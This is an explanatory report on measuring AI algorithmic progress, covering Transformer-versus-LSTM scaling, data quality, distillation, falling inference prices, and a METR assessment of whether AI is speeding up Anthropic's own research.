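The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer, close to the original 2017 design, by restoring the old normalisation, word-order encoding, activation function and schedule together. Multiplying the separate savings implies that the modern version should need 3.55 times less compute, but the measured saving was 1.33 times. Their explanation is that old and new parts work badly together, as a Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than in its own, so removing one new part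 overstates its contribution to progress. Another reading of the same training runs puts the combined saving at 2.7 times, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both estimates are below the product.

The biggest change in this period was the switch from the LSTM (long short-term memory network) to the Transformer. An LSTM reads a text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer keeps every earlier piece available and compares each piece with the others directly. During training it can process all the pieces at once, which suits chips that do many operations in parallel.

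At the small scale of these experiments, the whole step from an LSTM of 2012 to a modern Transformer saved a factor of 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for three improvements that they had not tested:

- a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, a design that splits parts of a network into many sections and uses only a few of them for each piece of text;
- a factor of 3 for better datasets;
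- a factor of 1.6 for better tokenisers, the programs that cut text into pieces.

The total is 76-fold, which falls short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 290.

### Two curves with different slopes

To find the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 29 million, and fitted a scaling law to each design:

L − 1.9 = K × C<sup>−a</sup>

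L is again the prediction error, C the training compute and 1.9 the error that no model can avoid. For the LSTM, K is 39.7 and the exponent a is 0.067. For the retro Transformer, K is 74.9 and a is 0.089. On a graph with logarithmic axes, both laws are straight lines, and the Transformer's falls more steeply.

The saving follows from setting the two errors equal. If a Transformer uses compute C, an LSTM reaches the same error with compute C<sub>LSTM</sub>, where

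39.7 × C<sub>LSTM</sub><sup>−0.067</sup> = 74.9 × C<sup>−0.089</sup>

Solving for C<sub>LSTM</sub> and dividing by C gives a saving proportional to C<sup>0.089/0.067 − 1</sup>, or about C<sup>0.33</sup>. The saving therefore roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, whereas it would be constant if the slopes were equal. The table uses the rounded fits.

| Compute used by the Transformer | Compute an LSTM would need | Saving |
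|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP | 6.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 6.5× |
| 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP | 2.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 29× |
| 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 130× |
| 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 6.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 600× |
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2,700× |

Every row compares the same two designs, so the growth from 6.5 to 2,700 comes entirely from larger training runs. The growth looks like software progress only when the LSTM is the baseline.

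The measured speed of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, because ordinary Transformers need about twice as much compute as the mixture-of-experts models at every scale.

The small components in the first table behave differently. Restoring the four old parts changed the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as no real difference. But if that gap persisted, it would slightly more than double the saving between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

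### Extrapolating to large models

A second improvement, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, also gained value with scale. Influential advice from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling after its first author, was to put most of a bigger training budget into a larger model rather than more text. A developer with 100 times more compute would train a model 29 times larger on 3.5 times more text. In 2022, the study behind a model called Chinchilla found that this was a poor balance. Under its formula, the same developer would train a model 8 times larger on 12.5 times more text.

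The old advice became more wasteful as training runs grew beyond 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula from the two recommendations, and by that formula, correcting the balance reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 7.3 at 10<sup>23</sup>.

At 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, taken as the frontier budget of 2023, switching from LSTMs to Transformers with the old balance between model size and data reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Rebalancing saves a further factor of 3.7 and everything else a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. In doublings, these gains are 8.5, 1.9 and 1.4 out of 11.7. The switch to Transformers therefore accounts for 72% of the total, and together with rebalancing, which also depends on scale, for 88%. Better data, better tokenisers or many small innovations might explain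 the remaining factor of 6.5 between this total and 22,000.

The first version of the paper put the total at 6,930. Epoch AI read a saving of more than 20,000-fold from that version's curves at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the scale of the largest runs on the trend line that the paper used for 2024 and 2025. But the experiments behind those curves stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP for Transformers and below 10<sup>17</sup> for LSTMs. The extrapolation spans at least five orders of magnitude, and the scale dependence might change over that range. Only the first row of the table above lies within the range that the researchers tested for both designs.

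Small errors in slope change the total a great deal over such a distance. If the gap between the exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger while the curves kept their measured values at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Poor tuning is a greater concern than the fits, which have an uncertainty of at most 0.001 in each exponent. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve. Similarly, experts long considered the optimiser SGD much worse than its rivals for Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that made it perform nearly as well.

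Earlier studies disagree on whether a network's design changes the slope at all. A study of speech models found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs, but a study of translation found little difference between several designs, including a hybrid of the two. The 22,000-fold figure is also extrapolated from a fitted formula, so its rough agreement with 3,360 is agreement between two uncertain calculations. There is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but the size of that advantage in the largest models is not well established.

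### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted advances by comparing each with its predecessor at a lower and a higher level of compute. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at both levels, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or even does harm, at the lower level but helps greatly at the higher one. They put the Transformer and mixture of experts in the compute-dependent group, and rotary encoding, layer normalisation and FlashAttention (a faster way of computing a Transformer's comparisons) in the compute-independent group.

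The estimates for the Transformer use results from the 2017 paper that introduced it. In English-to-French translation, the best rival system needed 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and a basic Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>, or 23 times less. A larger Transformer matched a combination of rival networks with 52 times less compute. Gundlach's fitted curves imply reductions of roughly 90 and 175 times at these scales. The comparison is loose, because translation is a different task and the rivals were more advanced than a plain LSTM. It still suggests that the gain was large well beyond the scale of Gundlach's experiments, though perhaps smaller than the curves predict.

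Sanderson and colleagues also trained small GPT-style models at two sizes. Compute-independent techniques together saved up to a factor of 3.5 in compute. Compute-dependent techniques made the smaller models worse and made roughly no difference at the larger size. This improvement with size is expected, but the experiments never reached a scale at which these techniques helped. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains that the team chose techniques that kept reappearing in successive model families and were feasible to test, which ruled out a full mixture of experts.

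Estimates of how much compute mixture of experts saves differ, and they rely on comparisons published by other researchers. Sanderson and colleagues adopt a 7-fold saving from one experiment and expect the largest benefits above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues put the saving at no more than 2-fold, because several controlled comparisons found less, and leave open whether it grows with scale.

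Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small tests and fail in large ones. Developers may also discard a method that does poorly in small tests but would have helped at a scale they could not afford to test.

### Better data as the main cause

A rival explanation is that most of the progress came from better training data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that remains after forecasters subtract the growth of compute. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter and rewrite text, mix sources deliberately and generate new material for the tasks they want their models to do well. They also pay heavily for better data. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than a billion dollars in revenue.

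Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, because they measured success by prediction error. Training on textbooks may help a model answer many more exam questions without improving its predictions of random web pages. To compare datasets, researchers have to test what the trained models can do.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much compute newer recipes and newer text each save. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model, starting with GPT-2, and a public text collection. They trained models on the different combinations of recipe and text with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while replacing the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

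The two gains overlap more than these figures suggest. Changing both the recipe and the data cut the compute needed by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 44-fold. The new recipe therefore added little for a developer who already had the new data. Patel and Han consider the two effects mostly independent, because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add in test scores don't necessarily multiply as compute savings.

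Patel and Han doubt that data matters as much in large models as in small ones. Poor text uses up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can absorb almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger collection of lower average quality. Most of the collections were also selected from the same web archive, and people can improve a fixed archive by selection only so many times.

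They also warn against dismissing the work on model design. Much of it prevented large training runs from failing, for example because numbers inside the network had grown out of control. This benefit barely shows up in experiments with small models. Gundlach's tests also leave it out, since they measure only how much compute normalisation and learning-rate schedules save, not how much more reliable they make training.

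Steven Byrnes, who says he is no expert on training language models, reached a similar division by another route. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts four other kinds of progress separately:

- methods that let models handle long texts, whose value he cannot quantify;
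- tuning for particular hardware;
- better data;
- changes such as reasoning and the use of images, which he thinks an efficiency figure cannot capture.

Tuning software for hardware can only help so much, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. Byrnes suspects that companies count some of the gains from this tuning twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and use of the chips falls from 60% to 40% of their capacity. If engineers restore it to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold gain in software. But the company is only using its chips as well as it did before the purchase, so anyone who multiplies that gain by the growth in compute counts it twice.

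Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small program that can train a model to match GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold reduction could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning and 8 from data. The total comes from actual costs, but he chose the four factors to fit it. They still resemble Patel and Han's later measurements, in which data also contributed more than model design.

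Scale dependence and better data largely explain different measurements. The 22,000-fold estimate comes from prediction error on standard texts, where the Transformer's steeper curve could matter a great deal and task-specific data should matter less. Data probably had more influence on the results of benchmark studies, which include some of the fastest yearly rates. Epoch AI thinks both causes are important but neither fully accounts for the numbers. It considers data the better explanation for recent progress, because capabilities have kept improving during a period when it saw little growth in training compute.

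### How distillation hides compute

Some of the apparent saving from better data is compute that somebody else has already used. This is clearest in distillation, where a small student model learns from a larger teacher. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the compute to train.

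Counting only DistilBERT's own training, the compute saving is about 33-fold. But DistilBERT, the student, could not exist without BERT, its teacher. Training both takes 103% of the original compute, so the first student saves nothing. If the teacher's training compute were divided among ten students, each would account for 13%, a saving of almost 8-fold. Running the teacher to produce its answers takes additional compute. The saving therefore depends on how many models learn from the same teacher, which developers rarely publish.

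Synthetic data, which is text an AI model writes to train other models, raises the same problem. A synthetic dataset can look like an advance in data quality when part of its value comes from the compute used to train the model that wrote it. If that model is large and no longer new, counts of recent compute also leave out its training.

Distillation mainly helps developers catch up, but it may sometimes contribute to frontier models too. Epoch AI considers it possible that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5, a much larger model.

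### Gains after training

None of these experiments covers post-training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) put post-training techniques on the same scale by estimating how much more training compute would have raised a benchmark score by the same amount. If a technique improves the score as much as using ten times the training compute, it counts as a 10-fold gain. According to Epoch AI's summary of their rough calculations, most individual techniques gave gains of between 5-fold and 30-fold.

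These figures are much larger than anything in Gundlach's table of components, but they measure gains on particular tests. A technique that helps a model solve mathematical problems may give a 30-fold gain on a mathematics test and none on a test of factual knowledge. Each figure also describes a single technique rather than a year of progress, and the gains from two techniques that correct the same mistakes do not multiply.

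The roughly 10-fold gain from the first reasoning models may be worth less to a company with many users, because the extra compute the models use for each answer can add up to more than the company saved in training.

Post-training may depend on scale too. Epoch AI thinks training GPT-2 to reason, or to follow human preferences, would probably have been wasted effort, although both became important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which better methods of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) changed the slope of the improvement curve. If this is typical, some of the gains from post-training come from the growth of the underlying models, though nobody has measured how much.

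### Measuring over months instead of a decade

Scale dependence also affects estimates of r, the returns to research effort. If some of the measured efficiency gain came from larger training runs, the usual estimate of r, a ratio of growth rates, is too high. This overstates the case for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster on fixed hardware.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the error is small. He distinguishes measuring progress over a decade from measuring it over a year or a few months, as he guesses AI companies do. He illustrates the difference with two calculations, using numbers he made up.

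In his example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The natural measure of progress is how much compute 2025's methods would have needed to match the new model. If they would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the saving is 10<sup>26</sup> divided by 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or a little over 3-fold. This overstates what the new methods would achieve on fixed hardware, because some of them may work better at the larger scale.

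The second calculation removes that advantage. The company trains a smaller model with 2026 methods and only 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the 2025 budget. It then estimates how much compute the old methods would need to match this model.

| | Usual calculation | Calculation with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the methods of 2026 | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Compute needed with the methods of 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
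| Saving | 3.3× | 2.5× |

With these numbers, growing compute contributed about a quarter of the year's doublings, and an estimate of r based on the first calculation would be about a third too high. The example only shows how to calculate the correction, so the real one could be smaller or larger.

The general argument does not depend on the invented figures. A calculation like Davidson's compares new methods with last year's, which already include the Transformer and the better balance between model size and training data. The growing advantage over LSTMs therefore does not affect the result. Only methods adopted during the year can distort it, and they have had little time to benefit from growth in compute. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture of experts saves a factor of 1.1 at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and 4 at 10<sup>25</sup>. If the saving rises steadily between those points,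 tripling the compute increases it by only about 13%.

This answers the objection for estimates that compare successive years inside one company, but not for those based on a decade of published models, where LSTMs and early Transformers help to set the baseline. Davidson is also guessing how companies measure their progress, including the rumoured gains of 10-fold a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the past importance of scale-dependent algorithms as only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to the future, and says they could support an argument either for or against an intelligence explosion.

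### Data that would settle the question

AI companies could answer much of this by doing Davidson's second calculation with real models. It requires one extra training run a year, using the newest methods and the previous year's compute, which in his example is a third of the new model's. If the saving at the old scale were nearly as large as at the new one, growing compute would explain little of the yearly progress. Davidson asks companies to publish such data. Repeating the comparison at several budgets would also show whether the curves for old and new methods are parallel or spread apart.

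Outsiders could test the extrapolation from LSTMs. Gundlach's fits imply that an LSTM needs about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP to match a retro Transformer trained with 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. That is less than a third of the compute in one of Patel and Han's largest runs, although tuning the LSTM properly would require many runs. If the LSTM needed only 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, the saving at that scale would be 10-fold instead of 29-fold, barely more than at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, and most of the extrapolated gain would disappear.

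Patel and Han propose repeating their data experiment with larger models to find out whether text or model design becomes more important as models grow. For post-training, better records would help more than new experiments. Developers would have to publish how much compute they spend on it and which models supplied the training text before anyone could calculate a yearly rate.

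## Prices: what a fixed level of capability costs

AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use, but they do publish prices, usually per million tokens. A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. If customers can get the same test performance for a fifth of last year's price, part of the saving probably comes from software that needs less computation per answer. Prices are therefore evidence of software progress in running models, a kind of progress that most of the estimates so far leave out.

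A price can also fall because chips get cheaper or sellers accept thinner profit margins. These effects multiply. Suppose the cheapest way to reach a certain score costs one-sixth of what it did a year ago. If cheaper chips account for a factor of 1.5 and thinner margins for a factor of 1.3, software accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.

### Dividing out hardware and competition

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues made this calculation with real prices. They used archived web pages to find language model prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then calculated the cost of running a whole test by multiplying each model's lowest available price per token by the number of tokens it had used on that test.

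They did this for GPQA Diamond (science questions at doctoral level), a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted this equation to the rest:

ln(cost) = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub> × ln(s / (1 − s)) + b<sub>2</sub> × t

Here s is the score as a fraction and t is time in years. The term with s accounts for better models costing more to run. At a constant score, the price falls by a factor of e<sup>−b<sub>2</sub></sup> each year. It fell 5.3-fold a year for GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold for AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is a 4.7-fold fall, but with only 13 data points the interval is too wide to rule out a price increase.

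Gundlach and colleagues repeated the fit with only open-weight models to remove the effect of competition. Anyone can download and serve such a model, so sellers can't charge much more than their costs. The researchers then divided the result by 1.43, assuming that the hardware cost of a given performance falls by 30% a year. The table splits the yearly fall in cost into its factors.

| | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
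|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost, all models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Part that disappears with open models only | 1.15× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Remainder, attributed to software | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| 90% interval for the remainder | 1.5× to 6.8× | 1.4× to 7.9× |

On these figures, the cost of a fixed score on open models halves about every five and a half months. If chips stopped getting cheaper and software kept improving at the same rate, the cost would halve every seven months.

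The choice of hardware figure makes little difference. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that performance per dollar rises 30% a year. Dividing by 1.3 would leave about 3.5-fold for software. Using the faster hardware growth since 2023, 1.49-fold a year, would leave 3.1-fold.

The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open models, not just the best value at each date, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than would be expected from cheaper hardware alone. They suggest that many developers aim for other qualities, such as speed, or for abilities the test does not cover. This explanation is plausible, but the 3-fold gain then describes the best offers on the market, not a typical model.

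The calculation also assumes that margins on open models stayed about the same. If their sellers cut margins too, software contributed less than 3-fold. Prices can move for commercial reasons. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks.

### Savings that come from more training

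Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, either by training a small model for much longer than usual or by distilling a large model into it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute reduces the compute needed to run a model by a factor of about ten. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as algorithmic progress, so their 3-fold figure includes savings of this kind.

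If developers increased the training compute of their small models 5-fold a year, as they have for frontier models, this exchange alone could cut running costs by a factor of 2.2 to 5 each year. That would be enough to explain most or all of the 3-fold gain. This is only an illustration, because the price data do not include training compute and extra training eventually stops improving a small model. But any savings from ever longer training would end if training compute stopped growing.

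*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still gives the price-based figure half the weight in its overall estimate of efficiency progress, because it treats the efficiency of running models as the ideal measure for its purpose.

### Price per token and cost per task

Epoch AI found much faster declines in an earlier analysis of token prices. It tracked the price of the cheapest model that had reached each of a range of scores on six benchmarks. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, for example, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024, when Microsoft released a small model called Phi 4. The fitted trend for that score is a 40-fold decline a year.

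The highest rates rest on very little data. Epoch AI's price list contains four models that match GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, all from a seven-month period in 2024. The price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 over that period. Extending the fitted line to a full year gives a rate close to 900-fold, but nobody observed a fall of that size.

The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. If the price per token halves but a new model writes ten times as much before it answers, the task costs five times as much. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models from its analysis for this reason. Among the models it included, the effect was modest. In the largest discrepancy, the price per token fell 400-fold a year, while the cost of running the test fell 200-fold a year.

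Gundlach and colleagues did count tokens, and they give this as one reason for their slower rates. Another is that they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Their third explanation, that Epoch AI's data include an unusually fast early period, fits the evidence less well, because Epoch AI's median rose from 50-fold to 200-fold when it removed all models from before January 2024.

Token prices are even less informative about agents, which work through a task in many steps. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money* (2026) compares agents that write code with models that only chat or reason about it. An agent repeatedly feeds its accumulated text back into the model, so most of its cost comes from reading rather than writing. Its total cost is far higher than that of chat or reasoning, even with a discount for text the model has already processed, and varies widely between attempts at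 the same problem.

A newer Epoch AI report, *The Plunging Price of Thought* by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, counts the tokens each model uses. It estimates that the cost of achieving a fixed benchmark score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. The data cover five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Costs fell by 50% to 52% a quarter in mathematics but 39% to 43% in games. The report estimates that the cost of computing fell 1.51-fold a year between 1940 and 2001, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

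The cost of achieving a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it. On average, the cost fell 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later, equivalent to 75-fold and about 5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar difference on GPQA Diamond, where costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level of capability can charge extra until competitors catch up, though they did not test this. If they are right, much of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins. Dividing their 13-fold figure by the recent growth in hardware price-performance leaves a factor of almost 9, but an unknown share of that comes from competition. They also warn that developers may train models specifically for capability tests, and that real customers don't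 keep switching to the cheapest model.

### Prices across the whole market

A customer who does not always choose the cheapest model has seen a slower decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks. The main method is a hedonic index, which economists use for products such as computers that improve quickly:

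ln(price) = α + β × capability + δ<sub>month</sub>

The coefficient β measures how much more sellers charge for a more capable model at a given time, and the month term δ measures how the price of a fixed level of capability changes over time. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

The prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year. Almost all of the decline in the price of a fixed level of capability came from new models that sold for about as much as the weaker models they surpassed. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, also finds slower declines when tracking market segments instead of fixed scores. Token prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. The models in each segment also improved over that time, so these rates understate how fast the price of a fixed capability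 fell.

A 40% annual decline is a factor of 1.7, well below the factor of 5 to 10 a year that Gundlach and colleagues report. Differences in method explain part of this gap, because Zhu's index covers the whole market and measures price per token. But even the price of the cheapest model with above-median capability fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year in Zhu's data. The period also matters, because the whole fall in Zhu's index came in 2025. The index showed no decline from January to July 2026, although the uncertainty interval for those months allows for a modest one.

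Zhu's result also depends heavily on the distances between models on the capability scale. Results on six of the ten benchmarks that connect older and newer models look as if some developers had trained on the questions. Removing those six barely changes the ranking of models but slows the estimated price decline. Across both versions of the scale and three ways of handling measurement error, the central estimates of the decline range from 29% to 59% a year.

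For the cost per completed task, Zhu obtained three trends that disagree even about direction.

| Months covered | Yearly change in cost per task | 95% interval (change in log cost) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| March to July 2026 | −38% | −1.45 to +0.62 |

Every interval includes no change, and the three series use different statistical windows, so the estimates don't establish that tasks became more expensive in 2025 and cheaper in 2026. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI models and prices, measured token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply the same counts to all earlier months. The November 2026 version of the paper withdraws an earlier version's result for cost per task. The data include only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and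 Roodman's cost trend, so they neither support nor contradict the 13-fold estimate.

### The cost of running the best models

Researchers can track the price of a benchmark score only after some model has reached it. Falling prices are therefore evidence of catch-up progress, but they do not show how fast software improves the best models.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on each of three benchmarks grew between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This cost can rise even as tokens get cheaper. If the price per token falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many tokens, the record costs 10 times as much. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its reasoning model o3 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI.

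Ord, who writes about the economics of AI agents, estimates that over seven years models grew 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. Epoch AI agrees with him that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well, and that harder tasks often need more steps.

Newer models are doing longer tasks, so higher bills do not mean that software has become less efficient. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares the models' cost with what people would charge for the same work. On tasks so long that current frontier models complete only half of them, the models cost about 3% as much as a human, and this share has not risen as the tasks have become longer.

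Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have improved if the cost of running the test had stayed constant. Among the best-value models, controlling for cost roughly halved the rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified it reduced the rate by less than a fifth, perhaps because reinforcement learning raised those scores without directly making models more expensive to run. Among record-setting models on GPQA Diamond, controlling for cost made no difference, but that sample had only seven models.

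This comparison is closer to a hardware stall than a price trend is, because it limits how much computation a user can afford. But it doesn't limit training compute, which developers were increasing every year, so even the steady gains in mathematics and programming may have depended on that increase.

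## Observation inside a laboratory: AI systems speeding up AI research

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored higher than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI pointed out in September that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train. Better software had improved the performance of frontier models within six months without a larger training run.

Epoch AI looked for an acceleration since 2023 in four public measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of one in three: the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics tests, and the logarithm of the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply.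 Several other curves also fitted any single measure well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate.

Public scores also don't show why progress has sped up. Teaching models to reason may have been a single discovery whose benefits will run out. Or AI systems may be doing a growing share of the research that improves them, in which case progress might keep speeding up even on a fixed stock of chips. Telling these explanations apart requires records that companies normally keep private. In late 2026, a group of outsiders examined some of those records.

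### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The outsiders came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November.

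*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by thezvi, includes METR's list of what it saw at Anthropic (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building their own successors). Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, past data on the efficiency of its algorithms, and figures for training compute in many areas, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. It cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, from a report of about 100 pages.

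The METR team had not expected a marked acceleration. Progress meets diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so the team thought speeding it up would probably take a remarkable increase in some other input. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's text, gives this reasoning and adds that team members still disagree.

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering all the evidence they saw, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, and they limit the claim to well-specified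 tasks.

Adding the newest, unreleased models raised Anthropic's estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9. The earlier figure comes from the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, the technical document that accompanies the model. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that the index jumped once, with a large model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

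METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute kept growing, but no faster than before. In the benchmark study by Ho and colleagues, the best models had gained 0.55 units of capability a year, about 0.27 of them from growing compute. Suppose Anthropic began with the same split and its total rate doubled to 1.1 while compute's contribution stayed at 0.27. Software's contribution would then have tripled, from 0.28 to 0.83. If training compute then stopped growing, progress would slow by about a quarter, compared with about half before the acceleration. Anthropic's actual split may differ, and the calculation assumes that software gains do not depend on growing compute.

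### Whether progress has really doubled

Ord gets a speed-up of only about 1.4 times from the same test scores. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability, which Ord leaves out. Suppose the index used to rise 10 points a year and rose 19 points in the latest year. If 5 of those points came from the jump, the underlying rate is 14 points, or 1.4 times the old one. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosted an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on the findings, calls Ord's argument the strongest objection she has seen.

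METR's confidence about compute doesn't fully resolve Ord's objection. Training compute can grow at a steady average rate and still arrive in large steps, and a line fitted to a single year that includes one large step will be too steep. METR repeated its analysis using other statistical methods, using other benchmarks, and leaving out certain models, and almost every version gave a factor of about two. But leaving out Mythos would not remove the jump if later models are as large. The unreleased models are better evidence against a single jump, because scores kept rising quickly after the jump. Even on Ord's reading, progress is still 40% faster than before.

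The researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the test scores. METR reports that the redacted evidence made it take a doubling more seriously, which is a reason to give its judgement some weight. But outsiders cannot check whether that evidence also resolves Ord's objection.

Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models instead of its own earlier models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests. If it was catching up, part of the acceleration would end once it drew level, and progress at the industry's frontier would have sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up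 convinced.

The comparison also depends on the earlier period. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20% higher, for instance, a speed-up of 1.9 would shrink to 1.6.

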